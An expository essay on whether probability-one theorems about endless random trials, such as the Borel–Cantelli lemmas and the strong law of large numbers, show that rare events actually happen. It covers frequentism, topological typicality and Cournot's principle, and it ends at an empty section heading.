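# Whether probability-one theorems about endless random trials show that rare events really happen

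## What a probability-one theorem says

A probability-one theorem is a mathematical result that assigns some event probability 1, the highest possible value. The best-known ones concern endless series of random trials. Suppose a machine draws a whole number between one and a million every second, forever, with every number equally likely and each draw independent of the others. By a theorem that the French mathematician Émile Borel published in 1909, the probability that the machine draws the number 7 at some time is 1, and so is the probability that it draws 7 infinitely often. Is someone who accepts the theorem justified in believing that 7 will come up?

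For this machine, the natural answer is yes, and it is hard to fault. But people have used the same theorem to argue that monkeys at typewriters will produce *Hamlet* and that exact copies of the Earth exist. It is much less clear how much of the support for those conclusions comes from the theorem. Working that out requires a few definitions, which can be explained with coin tosses.

### Models, events and an axiom about infinity

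Mathematicians describe random trials with a probability model, which consists of a set of possible outcomes and a rule that assigns probabilities to sets of them. Kolmogorov (1950) gives the example of two coin tosses in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English version of the 1933 monograph that established the modern axioms. The possible outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT. An event is a set of outcomes, so "both tosses come out the same" is the set containing HH and TT. If each outcome has probability 1/4, this event has probability 1/2. Probabilities must follow a few rules: none is negative, the whole set of outcomes has probability 1, and when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

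The mathematics alone doesn't establish how real coins behave. A model in which HH has a probability of 0.7 satisfies the rules of probability equally well, and only experience with a particular coin can show which model fits it.

Two events are independent when the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities, and the definition extends to longer lists of events in the same way. In the model above, heads on the first toss and heads on the second are independent, since 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Independence is again a property of the model. When scientists may treat real events as independent is a separate question, which Kolmogorov counted among the most important problems in the philosophy of the natural sciences.

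Now suppose the tossing never ends. An outcome is then an infinite sequence such as HTTHT…, and every single sequence, including the one with tails at every toss, has probability 0. This is because the probability of matching a sequence's first n tosses is 1/2^n, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The event "at least one head" contains every sequence except the all-tails one, so its probability is 1. Mathematicians say that such an event happens almost surely, meaning that the outcomes in which it fails have total probability 0. Such outcomes may still exist, as the all-tails sequence does here.

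The probability of "infinitely many heads" is harder to find. We start with the opposite event, "only finitely many heads", and split it into cases by where the last head falls. For the last head to fall on toss 5, every later toss must be tails, which has probability 0. The same holds for every other toss, and the case of no heads at all also has probability 0. To combine these infinitely many cases, we need the axiom of countable additivity. Under this axiom, if infinitely many mutually exclusive events can be listed one by one, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. So "only finitely many heads" has probability 0, and heads come up infinitely often almost surely.

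Kolmogorov introduced this axiom only in his second chapter, because it is the only one that deals specifically with infinitely many events. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected it. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (Regazzini, 2012) describes him as one of the most convinced advocates of probabilities that add up only over finite lists. Without the axiom, the string of zeros proves nothing, because some finitely additive rules agree with the fair coin on every finite run of tosses and still give "only finitely many heads" a positive probability.

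Rejecting countable additivity rules out less than it may seem to, however. The probability of at least one head cannot be lower than 1 − 1/2^n for any n, since that is the probability of a head within the first n tosses, so it must be 1. This argument doesn't use countable additivity, so someone who wants to show only that a rare event happens at least once, in trials with a fixed chance, can do without the axiom. The axiom is needed to show that the event happens infinitely often.

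### The two lemmas

Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be events, and let pₙ be the probability of Aₙ. Two results are named after Borel and Francesco Paolo Cantelli, an Italian actuary and probabilist.

By the **first Borel–Cantelli lemma**, if the sum of the events' probabilities, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, is finite, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen.

*Proof.* If infinitely many of the events happen, then for every m at least one of Aₘ, Aₘ₊₁, Aₘ₊₂, … happens. The probability that at least one event on a list happens is at most the sum of the events' probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. So the probability that infinitely many happen is at most pₘ + pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … for every m. Since the whole sum is finite, this remainder shrinks to 0 as m grows, so the probability that infinitely many happen is 0.

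**Second Borel–Cantelli lemma.** If the events are independent and the sum of their probabilities, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, is infinite, then with probability 1 infinitely many of the events happen.

*Proof.* For any probability p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718…. By independence, the probability that none of the events from Aₘ to A_M happens is (1 − pₘ)(1 − pₘ₊₁)…(1 − p_M), which is at most e^(−(pₘ + … + p_M)). As M grows, the sum in the exponent increases without limit, so for every m the probability that no event happens from Aₘ onwards is 0. If only finitely many events happen, then none happens from some Aₘ onwards. By countable additivity, the probability that this is true for at least one m is also 0, so the probability that only finitely many events happen is 0.

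Both proofs follow *Probability Theory*, Oliver Knill's Harvard lecture notes. Both use countable additivity. Only the second uses independence, and only to multiply the probabilities.

When trials are independent, the sum of their chances of success determines whether successes continue for ever. People who reason loosely from these theorems tend to forget this and assume that anything with some chance of happening on every trial must eventually happen. Suppose independent trials are numbered 2, 3, 4 and so on, and trial n succeeds with chance 1/n. The probability that trials 2 to N all fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N, which approaches zero as N grows. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows slowly (the first million terms total less than 14) but is infinite, so with probability one successes continue for ever, though at longer and longer intervals.

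Now suppose trial n succeeds with probability 1/n² instead, starting from trial 2. Every trial still has a chance above 0, but 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 0.645, so by the first lemma there are almost surely only finitely many successes. The probability that trials 2 to N all fail is (N + 1)/(2N), which approaches 1/2 as N grows, so there is an even chance that the endless series produces no successes at all. After trial 100, the probability of at least one success in all the remaining trials is 1/101.

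The chances over endless trials add up to infinity if each one stays above some fixed positive number, like the machine's one in a million, but their sum may be finite or infinite if they shrink toward zero.

Unlike the first lemma, the second can fail when the events are not independent. The standard counterexample, which the Harvard notes include, uses a random point x between 0 and 1, where the probability that x lands in an interval is the interval's length. Let Aₙ be the event that x lies in [0, 1/n]. Its probability is 1/n, so the probabilities have an infinite sum, as in the series of trials above that never ran out of successes. But if x is 0.03, the events A₁ to A₃₃ happen and no later ones do. Any x above 0 lies in only finitely many of the intervals, and x = 0, the only point in all of them, has probability 0. So the probability that infinitely many of the events happen is 0, whereas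 it would be 1 for independent events with the same probabilities.

The conclusion fails because one random choice settles every event at once. The same thing happens if you toss a fair coin once and copy the result down forever. Each entry has probability 1/2 of being heads, so the probabilities have an infinite sum, but the probability that heads ever appears is 1/2. Mathematicians have extended the second lemma to certain classes of dependent events, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Borel-Cantelli lemma* records, but they have to prove it separately for each class.

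### What happens in a finite number of trials

No one has ever observed an endless series. For N independent trials, each with chance p, the calculation is elementary. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

The approximation is good when p is small, and it comes from the same comparison of 1 − p with e^(−p) as the proof of the second lemma. It also errs on the safe side, as the true probability is never below 1 − e^(−Np). The quantity Np is the expected number of successes, and for rare events it is practically all that matters. For the machine that draws one number a second, with p equal to one in a million, the figures are these:

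| Expected number of 7s (Np) | Draws (N) | Running time | Probability of at least one 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | under 3 hours | 0.00995 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | about 12 days | 0.632 |
| 5 | 5,000,000 | about 58 days | 0.993 |

When Np is well below 1, the probability is nearly equal to Np. At Np = 1, the event still fails to happen more than a third of the time, though many people would expect it to be due. At Np = 5, it fails to happen about seven times in a thousand.

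If p is fixed and N grows without end, the last column climbs towards 1 without reaching it at any finite N. The probability-one statement is the limit of that column, and the limit doesn't depend on p. In endless draws, 7 comes up with probability 1 whether a machine draws from a million numbers or from 10^100. By the finite formula, however, the first machine has an even chance of having drawn a 7 after about eight days, and the second after about 2 × 10^92 years. For any degree of confidence short of 1, the formula gives a number of trials that suffices, but that number depends on p, so nobody can work it out from the theorem alone.

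The statement that the event happens infinitely often is even more detached. It describes one of a class of events that, as the Harvard notes explain, stay the same when a finite part of the series changes. If the first billion chances are set to 0, the remaining sum is still infinite, so the conclusion still holds. The theorem alone therefore gives no information about the first billion trials, or about any other stretch that a person could wait through.

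For the same reason, no finite record could count against the probability-one claim. If the machine ran for a hundred years without a 7, the probability in the model that one will come later would still be 1. Any sensible observer would nevertheless conclude, from the finite formula alone, that something is wrong with the machine, because Np would by then be above 3,000 and the probability of such a record, if the model were right, would be too small to take seriously.

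### What Borel proved, what Cantelli added, and a warning

In 1909 Borel considered an infinite series of independent trials, each with its own chance of success, and asked for the probability of exactly k successes and the probability of infinitely many. He answered that the second probability is 0 if the chances have a finite sum and 1 if the sum is infinite. That question had never come up before, because a finite series cannot contain infinitely many successes. Barone and Novikoff (1978), in *A History of the Axiomatic Formulation of Probability from Borel to Kolmogorov*, examined Borel's paper line by line and found its reasoning poor. They cite the mathematician Mark Kac's remark that all of its theorems are true and almost all of its proofs are false.

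One of the flaws affects how far the theorem should be trusted in use. Borel proved his result for independent trials, but then applied it to trials that depend on one another. In one application he wrote a randomly chosen number as a continued fraction, 1/(a₁ + 1/(a₂ + …)), and treated the whole numbers a₁, a₂ and so on as independent draws, which they are not. His conclusion was correct, but proving the infinite-sum half of it took a new argument. Since Borel overlooked the theorem's main premise in the same paper where he proved it, people who have used the theorem for other purposes probably haven't always checked that premise either.

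In 1917, Cantelli proved the finite-sum half without assuming independence, which gives the first lemma in the form above. He used the inequality from that proof, which goes back to George Boole. Regazzini (2005), in *Probability and statistics in Italy during the First World War*, highlights Cantelli's step from finitely many events to infinitely many. Cantelli stated this step as an assumption, adding that it "is not open to objections of a theoretical nature" and agrees with the idea of probability that people get from experience. The assumption amounts to countable additivity, and de Finetti objected to it in 1930, in an exchange of papers with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

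Historians differ in emphasis over Borel's part in that axiom. Fréchet credited him with bringing countable additivity into probability in 1909, and Shafer and Vovk (2003) follow Fréchet in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. Barone and Novikoff find that Borel seldom used it, often didn't notice when he did, and looked for ways to avoid it. He wrote of infinitely many cases of probability 0 that "one cannot conclude without special care that the total probability is zero". The two accounts are compatible, because Borel's theorem depends on countable additivity even if he was uncomfortable with it. His discomfort was reasonable, since nobody had yet stated it as an axiom.

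Borel explained in 1909 that "probability one" means, precisely, that a person can profitably bet, at arbitrarily long odds, that the number of successes will exceed any number m fixed in advance. He was describing a limit over finite series, in which the probability of more than m successes approaches 1 as the series gets longer. Each such bet is settled after some finite number of trials. In a lecture to the 1928 congress of mathematicians in Bologna, *Le calcul des probabilités et les sciences exactes* (Borel 1929), he discussed properties that hold with probability 1 for a randomly chosen point. He warned against confusing a probability equal to one with certainty, and thought it more correct to call such probabilities "asymptotic to unity".

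Borel's bluntest caution is in his 1941 book *Le jeu, la chance*, which Sangalli (2016) quotes in English in *Gambling on the existence of other universes*. Borel wrote that results of this kind "can only be applied in the realm of mathematics", where we can freely imagine an experiment repeated infinitely many times. Read literally, the warning applies to the endless repetition and not to the finite formula. Sangalli goes further and holds that a probabilistic result cannot convincingly establish that anything exists in the real world, which seems too strong. A person who expects at least one 7 from two months of draws is relying on a probabilistic result and is surely entitled to. Sangalli's argument is stronger when he observes that the theorem is mathematics, whereas the claim that a physical system satisfies its hypotheses is empirical.

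So anyone who starts from a probability-one theorem and wants to arrive at a fact has three steps to take.

1. The model fits the system. The chances must be what the model takes them to be, or at least have an infinite sum, and the trials must be independent or close enough to it.
2. The trials are endless, or numerous enough for the finite formula to give a probability near 1.
3. Probability 1, or a probability very near it, warrants the belief that the event happens.

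The drawing machine may fail to draw at random or to run for ever. If it is a computer program that produces its numbers by a fixed rule from a limited memory, it must eventually repeat itself, and a number missing from the cycle will never come up after that, however random the output looks. If it is made of metal, it will wear out, and the chance that a given number has come up by then depends on how many draws it made. Even if the draws are perfectly random and go on for ever, the model still contains sequences in which 7 never appears. They have total probability 0, but they are among the possible outcomes, and no theorem of probability proves that the actual sequence is not one of them. Ruling them out requires a further principle about what it is reasonable to believe when a probability is 0 or very small.

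## The share of heads in an endless series of tosses

Suppose that "this coin has a 1/2 chance of heads" meant that half of the tosses in an endless series would be heads. Probabilities would then be facts about what happens, and nobody would need a further principle to link the two. The laws of large numbers seem to support this idea, because they connect the probability of an event with the share of trials on which it happens.

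### The weak law and the strong law

The share of heads in n independent tosses of a fair coin is the number of heads divided by n. The **weak law of large numbers**, which goes back to Jacob Bernoulli, implies that for any margin ε > 0, the probability that this share differs from 1/2 by ε or more approaches 0 as n grows. The **strong law of large numbers**, which Borel stated in 1909, implies that the share converges to 1/2 with probability 1. This means that for each ε there is almost surely a toss after which the share always stays within ε of 1/2. Both laws hold for an event of any fixed probability p, with p in place of 1/2.

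The weak law deals with one value of n at a time, so by itself it does not rule out the share leaving the margin infinitely often, at longer and longer intervals. Successes follow this pattern in independent trials where the nth trial succeeds with probability 1/n.

Both laws can be proved using a running total, Sₙ, which is the number of heads minus the number of tails after n tosses. The share of heads differs from 1/2 by at least ε exactly when |Sₙ| ≥ 2εn.

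*Weak law.* Multiplying out Sₙ² gives n² products of two scores. A product of scores from two different tosses averages 0, because the tosses are independent and each score averages 0. A score multiplied by itself is always 1, and there are n such products, so the average of Sₙ² is n. Now let q be the probability that Sₙ² is at least 4ε²n². The average of Sₙ² must be at least q × 4ε²n², so q is at most n/(4ε²n²), or

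1/(4nε²).

This approaches 0 as n grows, which proves the weak law.

*Strong law.* Let Aₙ be the event that the share is off by ε or more after n tosses. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, it is enough to show that the probabilities of these events have a finite sum. The bound just found is too weak to show that, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. The fourth power of Sₙ gives a better one. Multiplying it out gives n⁴ products of four scores, and a product averages 0 if any toss appears in it an odd number of times. What remains is n products in which one toss appears four times, and 3n(n − 1) in which two tosses appear twice each (there are three ways to pair off four places). Each of these equals 1, so the average of Sₙ⁴ is 3n² − 2n, which is less than 3n². By the same reasoning as before, the probability of Aₙ is at most 3n²/(16ε⁴n⁴), or

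3/(16ε⁴n²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, the lemma applies, and the share almost surely falls outside the margin only finitely many times. The same argument works for the margins 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on. Each margin has a set of exceptional sequences with probability 0, and by countable additivity the union of these sets also has probability 0. For every sequence outside that union, the share converges to 1/2.

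The first lemma is the right one to use here because it doesn't require independent events, and the events Aₙ are far from independent. If the share of heads is far off after 1,000 tosses, it will be nearly as far off after 1,001. The proof uses the independence of the tosses only to work out the averages.

### What a limit leaves open

If the first million tosses all come up tails and the later tosses alternate between heads and tails forever, the share of heads is 0.4995 after a billion tosses, and its limit is exactly 1/2. If the first million tosses split evenly and every later toss comes up heads, the limit is 1. Any record of the first million tosses is compatible with any limit from 0 to 1, so we can't predict anything about those tosses from the limit alone.

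The model of a fair coin yields predictions because it assigns a probability to every finite record. For a margin of ε = 0.01, the bound 1/(4nε²) shows that the probability of the share of heads falling outside the range 0.49 to 0.51 is at most 0.25 after 10,000 tosses and at most 0.0025 after a million. The actual probabilities are much smaller, about 0.047 and less than 10^−88. But each of these predictions is itself a statement about probability. More tosses reduce the probability of a miss, but never to 0, since n tails in a row have probability 1/2^n.

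The strong law covers all later tosses at once, and it too has a finite version. By Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a sharper bound than the two above, the probability that the share is off by ε or more after n tosses is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With ε = 0.01, adding up these bounds for every n from 100,000 onwards gives about 0.00002. In the model, the probability that the share is off by 0.01 or more at toss 100,000 or any later toss is therefore at most about 0.00002. This is much more useful than knowing only that the share converges, but it is still a probability.

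### Littlewood's circle

The Cambridge mathematician J. E. Littlewood thought this difficulty was very deep. In a 1953 essay that appears in *Littlewood's Miscellany* (Littlewood 1986), he began with predictions that nobody doubts. If someone draws a card at random from a full pack 1,300 times, the number of aces should be near 100. There is about an even chance that it will be between 94 and 106, and less than one chance in a million that it will be outside 50 to 150. Littlewood argued that pure mathematics alone cannot establish claims about real cards, so these predictions must rest on at least one basic proposition about the world, which he called A.

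He then tried to write A down. A might be the claim that if someone throws a die again and again, the proportion of sixes is certain to approach a limit p. That would at least define the probability of a six. But we couldn't use it to work out whether 1,000 throws are enough for the proportion to come close to p, so A needs a clause about how fast the proportion converges. It isn't certain that the proportion will be within a given margin of p after 1,000 throws, so the clause can only give a probability that it will be, and A was supposed to explain probability.

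Littlewood thought that every other candidate for A would fail in the same way. He also did not accept evidence from experience in its place. To say that the theory's past success supports it is to say that this success makes the theory more probable, and that claim already depends on A.

He seems right that probability can't be defined away like this, and that no theorem will supply the missing proposition. But his remark about experience proves less than he wanted, because no standard of evidence, in probability or anywhere else, can be justified without relying on some standard of evidence. People can still adopt a rule for acting on very small probabilities and acknowledge that it is a rule.

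### Defining probability by an imagined series

Some philosophers and mathematicians have tried to do what Littlewood thought impossible. The simplest attempt defines the probability of an event as the share of actual trials on which it happens. On that definition, a coin tossed exactly three times and then melted down could not have had a 1/2 chance of heads, and no probability could be irrational. **Hypothetical frequentism** avoids these problems by imagining an infinite series of tosses. The probability of heads is p if and only if the share of heads in that series would converge to p. Richard von Mises developed the best-known theory of this kind in the 1920s. He also required that the limit stay the same under any admissible rule for picking out tosses, such as "take every second one".

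Alan Hájek's *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009) collects objections to this definition, several of which concern the imagined series itself. To define the probability that a radium atom decays, we have to imagine infinitely many radium atoms, but the universe has only about 10^80 atoms of all kinds. It is hard to see why facts about such a different world should settle the chances in ours. There may not even be such facts. If nobody tosses the coin a tenth time, and the toss would have been a matter of chance, nothing seems to determine whether it would have landed heads or tails. The same is true of every later toss, and so of the whole series.

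Even if there is a definite series, its share of heads may not have a limit. For example, the series could run one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. Its share of heads would then swing forever between about 2/3 and 1/3. A fair coin could produce this series, just as it could produce one whose share of heads converges to 1/3. The strong law gives such series probability 0, but if probabilities are limiting shares, as frequentists hold, this means only that the share of such series in an endless collection of endless series would converge to 0. The collection could still contain infinitely many of them, including ours.

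The limit can also depend on the order of the trials. If heads and tails alternate, the share of heads converges to 1/2. If we list the same tosses as two heads, then a tail, then the next two heads, then the next tail, and so on, every toss still appears exactly once, but the share converges to 2/3. In a finite series, the share is the same in any order. We can list tosses in the order they take place, but this doesn't help much with radium atoms that exist side by side, because they have no order until somebody lists them.

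Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical Frequencies as Approximations*, accepts most of this but draws a different conclusion. He uses philosopher of science John Norton's distinction between an approximation, which is an inexact description of a real system, and an idealization, which is a separate, perhaps fictional, system that resembles it. A limit can provide an approximation even when there is no good idealization. For example, the ratio of a sphere's surface to its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius. The ratio approaches 0 as the sphere grows, and 0 is a good approximation for very large spheres, though there is no infinite sphere. If a ball of radius 1 is instead stretched into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ellipsoid approaches an endless cylinder, but a finite cylinder stretched toward the same endless cylinder has a ratio that approaches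 2. The right value for long ellipsoids therefore has to come from how finite ellipsoids behave, because the infinite cylinder doesn't determine it.

Steeger wants to treat frequencies the same way. He defines a probability as a limiting value that lies within some chosen tolerance of the share of heads in an actual, finite set of tosses. The endless series is a device for stating that value precisely, and it doesn't matter what its tenth toss was or whether someone could reorder it.

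This answers the objections about bizarre worlds and about order fairly well. But it makes probability a rather thin notion, as Steeger concedes, since it depends partly on the tolerance one chooses and no longer explains why gamblers can't exploit a coin. It also doesn't break Littlewood's circle. To work out how many tosses it takes before the share should be within 0.01 of the limit, Steeger uses the standard deviation of the share, √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how far the share is *likely* to stray.

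### A defence from the strong law

Spanos (2013), in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference*, uses the strong law to defend frequentism. He concedes that the law doesn't imply that the particular numbers someone records will converge to p, and that it gives no information about how close they are after any given number of trials. He blames von Mises for confusing convergence of recorded numbers with the kind the strong law establishes. Spanos treats the "long run" as a way of picturing a model that someone could in principle run repeatedly, for example on a computer, so it doesn't require a physical coin that lasts for ever.

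Spanos also answers a charge of circularity that the statistician Dennis Lindley made in 1965. Lindley pointed out that a large gap between the share and p is never impossible, only unlikely, and that "unlikely" refers to probability. Spanos replies that the strong law follows from the axioms, and that "with probability 1" in it means only that the exceptional set has measure 0, in the mathematical sense in which a single point on a line has length 0. That is correct and shows that the theorem isn't circular, but it doesn't answer Littlewood's complaint, which was about applying the theorem to real dice.

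To apply it, Spanos adds the assumption that the data are a "truly typical" product of the model, and he insists on testing this assumption. One test counts the runs (unbroken stretches of heads or tails) in a record. Too few or too many runs suggest that the tosses weren't independent. But "too few" means so few that independent tosses would hardly ever produce them, so the test relies on a judgement about small probabilities.

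Spanos suggests that one can also define typical records without mentioning probability, as those that no computer program much shorter than the record could print. A record of a million tails is not typical, because a very short program can print it. But a fair coin gives every record of n tosses the same probability, 1/2^n, so a record with a short program is unlikely to come up only because there are few such records. Anyone who expects not to see one is expecting something improbable not to happen, which is an instance of Cournot's principle.

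For actual inference, Spanos uses the model to calculate probabilities for a finite number of tosses instead of relying on the limit. He considers the probability that the share of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin differs from 0.5 by at least 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.271. He prefers to use the full distribution of the number of heads and puts the probability at 0.0455. That figure is a bell-curve approximation, and adding up the exact probabilities gives about 0.057.

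### "Almost all" depends on the yardstick

People often express the strong law by saying that the share of heads converges to 1/2 in almost all sequences. "Almost all" means "all but a set of probability 0", and the probabilities come from the model. The phrase can suggest that someone counted the sequences and found few exceptions, which would be a reason to expect the share to converge to 1/2 in the actual sequence. But there are infinitely many sequences of each kind, so one can't compare them by counting. For a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, the sequences in which the share converges to 1/2 have total probability 0, and the share converges to 0.6 in almost all sequences.

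Mathematicians have another way of calling a set negligible, which doesn't use probabilities. A set of sequences is *nowhere dense* if, whatever the tosses so far, some finite run of further tosses would rule out every sequence in the set. A set is **meagre** if it can be covered by a list of nowhere dense sets, one for each whole number. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) explains why it is reasonable to call meagre sets small. For example, combining a list of meagre sets, one for each whole number, gives another meagre set, and no meagre set contains every sequence that starts with a given finite run of tosses.

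By this standard, the sequences that obey the strong law are negligible. Let F_N be the set of sequences in which the share of heads never exceeds 2/3 from toss N onwards. Every sequence whose share converges to 1/2 belongs to F_N for some N. But each F_N is nowhere dense. Whatever the tosses so far, a long enough run of heads will push the share above 2/3 at some toss after N, and every sequence that begins this way is outside F_N. So the sequences whose share converges to 1/2 form a meagre set, even though their probability is 1. A similar argument shows that in a topologically typical sequence, meaning one outside some meagre set of exceptions, the share of heads comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

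A game that Belot describes makes this less mysterious. Two players take turns adding a finite run of heads and tails to a growing sequence. The first player wins if the finished sequence belongs to a given set, and the second wins if it doesn't. The second player has a winning strategy exactly when the set is meagre. If the set consists of the sequences that obey the strong law, the second player can win by adding enough heads on every turn to lift the share of heads above 2/3. A player can do this deliberately, but a fair coin would have to produce longer and longer runs of heads by chance, over and over. Whether a set is meagre depends on which continuations are possible, not on how probable they are.

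The yardsticks disagree however probabilities are assigned to the endless sequences, not just for a fair coin. According to a theorem that Belot takes from the mathematician John Oxtoby, every such assignment gives probability 0 to some set whose complement is meagre, which makes the set overwhelmingly large in the topological sense.

Belot uses this against a well-known family of results about learning. A Bayesian has credences, or degrees of belief, that obey the rules of probability, and revises them in a standard way as evidence comes in. Joseph Doob proved a theorem, restated in *Deceptive Credences* (2020), that a Bayesian's credence in a hypothesis converges to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of data sequences to which that Bayesian gives probability 0. Bayesians have found this reassuring, but Belot finds it arrogant because it forces them to be certain of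 success even at problems designed to defeat them.

In his main example, someone sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and has to judge whether the number is rational, which means that the digits eventually repeat. Suppose this person is open-minded: whatever the digits so far, some further digits would make them think the number is probably rational, and others would make them think it probably isn't. Then the argument about the share of heads applies again. In a topologically typical sequence, the person's credence that the number is rational keeps crossing 1/2 and never converges to the truth, even though they are certain in advance that it will.

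The coin gives some reason to doubt that this is a fault. By the topological standard, it is typical for the share of heads to swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1, but no one takes this as a reason to expect it of a fair coin. Belot could fairly reply that a fair coin comes with its own probabilities, whereas he uses topology for hypotheses that don't. Still, a set's topological largeness is not, by itself, a reason to expect anything. *Pride and Probability* (2024) uses Belot's own topological standard and shows that convergence to the truth is typical by that standard too for several natural classes of problems. But it also shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which convergence is atypical, so Belot's complaint still holds in a narrower form.

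### 350,757 real tosses

Even someone who accepts measuring sets of sequences by probability still has to find out which probabilities a real coin has. The usual model gives heads a 1/2 chance on every toss, whatever the earlier tosses were. In 2007, Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery predicted from the physics of a tossed coin that this model is slightly off, estimating that a coin lands the same way up as it started about 51% of the time. People make a coin wobble as they flip it, so the side that started facing up faces up for slightly more of the flight.

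*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction with 350,757 flips. Forty-eight people filmed themselves flipping coins of 44 types and catching them in the hand, mostly in sequences of 100. They chose the starting side of the first flip in each sequence at random, and started every later flip from the side that had just landed up.

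The coins came up heads 175,421 times, a share of 0.5001. They landed on their starting side 178,079 times, a share of 0.508. If every flip had had an even chance of landing on its starting side, the probability of an excess or shortfall this large would have been around 10^−19.

The share of flips that landed on the same side they started on ranged from 0.487 to 0.601 across people. When Bartoš and colleagues treated all the flips as alike, the data favoured a same-side bias over no bias by a factor of about 10^17, but the factor fell to 2,359 when they allowed for differences between people. That is still very strong evidence. The participants knew what the experiment was testing, so some may have influenced the results. The researchers think this is unlikely but can't completely rule it out.

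When applying the strong law, how the coins were flipped matters more than the size of the bias. Each flip started with the side up that had just landed up, so a same-side bias made each result slightly more likely to match the one before, and the flips were not independent. In a model with this kind of dependence, the share of heads would still converge to 1/2, because the bias favours heads after a head and tails after a tail equally. If the same people had started every flip of the same coins with heads up, and their bias had stayed constant, the share would have converged to about 0.508. But the bias faded with practice, and the researchers suggest that about 10,000 flips might be enough to remove nearly all of it.

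An error this small hardly affects the share of heads in a few hundred tosses. It matters much more for rare events, because it compounds with each toss. If each toss has a 0.508 chance of repeating the last result, ten identical results in a row are about 15% more probable than in the usual model, and a hundred in a row are about 4.8 times as probable.

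## A lottery and the rule that very improbable events do not happen

A lottery sells a million tickets and draws one winner, with every ticket equally likely to win. Ticket 483,112 has a probability of 0.999999 of losing. Most people would go further and say that it will lose. No theorem of probability justifies that step, and anyone who concludes that something happens because its probability is 1 takes the same step. The best-known rule for taking it is **Cournot's principle**, under which we may expect an event of very small probability, named in advance, not to happen on a single trial.

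### From moral certainty to Kolmogorov's two principles

Jacob Bernoulli proved the weak law of large numbers, but he needed such a rule to apply it. To estimate a probability from a real series of trials, he had to assume that the share of successes was close to that probability, which the law makes only very probable. In his 1713 book, he called something morally certain if its probability falls imperceptibly short of full certainty. Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, quote his suggestion that magistrates should set the limit, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000.

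Antoine-Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, took his examples from physics. A heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but the probability of this is "infinitely small", and in 1843 he called it physically impossible. He added that probability theory is connected to the world only because it rules out such events. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, believe he was the first to say this explicitly. Cournot used "infinitely small" to mean exceedingly small. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, finds the same attitude in Borel and his French colleagues, who treated a probability of 0 as an idealization of a very small one.

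Paul Lévy made the clearest case for Cournot's claim in a 1925 textbook. He thought the idea of equally likely cases was enough for the mathematics, but that probabilities based on it alone were subjective. If a coin has a 1/2 chance of heads, we can't predict any single toss, but the share of heads in a million tosses will almost certainly be between 0.49 and 0.51. Once we agree to treat that as certain, we can check the 1/2 against a record of tosses. For Lévy, this made an objective probability a physical constant, like a length or a weight, that people measure by counting. Borel later called the principle "the only law of chance" and proposed numerical limits below which a probability is negligible. Maurice Fréchet, another French mathematician, named it after Cournot in 1949.

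Kolmogorov gave the subject two pages of his 1933 monograph. He considered conditions that can be repeated without limit, such as those for tossing a coin twice, and stated two principles for an event with probability P:

- **Principle A.** If the conditions are repeated many times, one can be practically certain that the share of trials on which the event happens will differ only slightly from P.
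- **Principle B.** If P is very small, one can be practically certain that the event will not happen on a single trial.

Principle A seems to follow from Principle B. If we treat many independent repetitions as one large trial, the weak law makes a share far from P very improbable, so Principle B applies to that event. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, asks why Kolmogorov kept both. The explanation he finds most convincing is that Principle A gives a way to measure probabilities, and therefore a reason to accept the axioms. When two events can't both happen, the number of trials on which either happens is the sum of their separate counts, so their shares add, and their probabilities should too.

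That argument covers only finite lists of events. Kolmogorov thought it almost impossible to explain what countable additivity means in experience. Principle A therefore does not support countable additivity, the axiom behind "7 comes up infinitely often".

Principle B is what Fréchet called the strong form of Cournot's principle. In the weak form, an event of very small probability will happen only rarely over many trials. Fréchet preferred the weak form, as did the Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov. But it gives the holder of ticket 483,112 no reason to expect to lose this week, though it sounds safer. Applying it to a particular series of trials also requires the strong form. If the ticket-holder plays the same number every week for fifty years, or 2,600 draws, the probability of winning more than once is about 3 in a million. To conclude that this won't happen, the ticket-holder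 has to treat the fifty years as a single trial and disregard a small probability, as in the strong form.

Many people rejected the principle. The English logician John Venn called it a common mistake to assume that a very unlikely event will not happen, and the textbook author Emanuel Czuber objected that an event can happen however small its probability. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries held that Bernoulli's theorem shows only that a large deviation is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes. Shafer observes that people who agree with von Kries will still act as if the deviation won't happen. Bruno de Finetti agreed that we should act this way, but he thought that doing so was already part of what it means to have a very low degree of belief, so no extra principle was needed.

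### A million tickets

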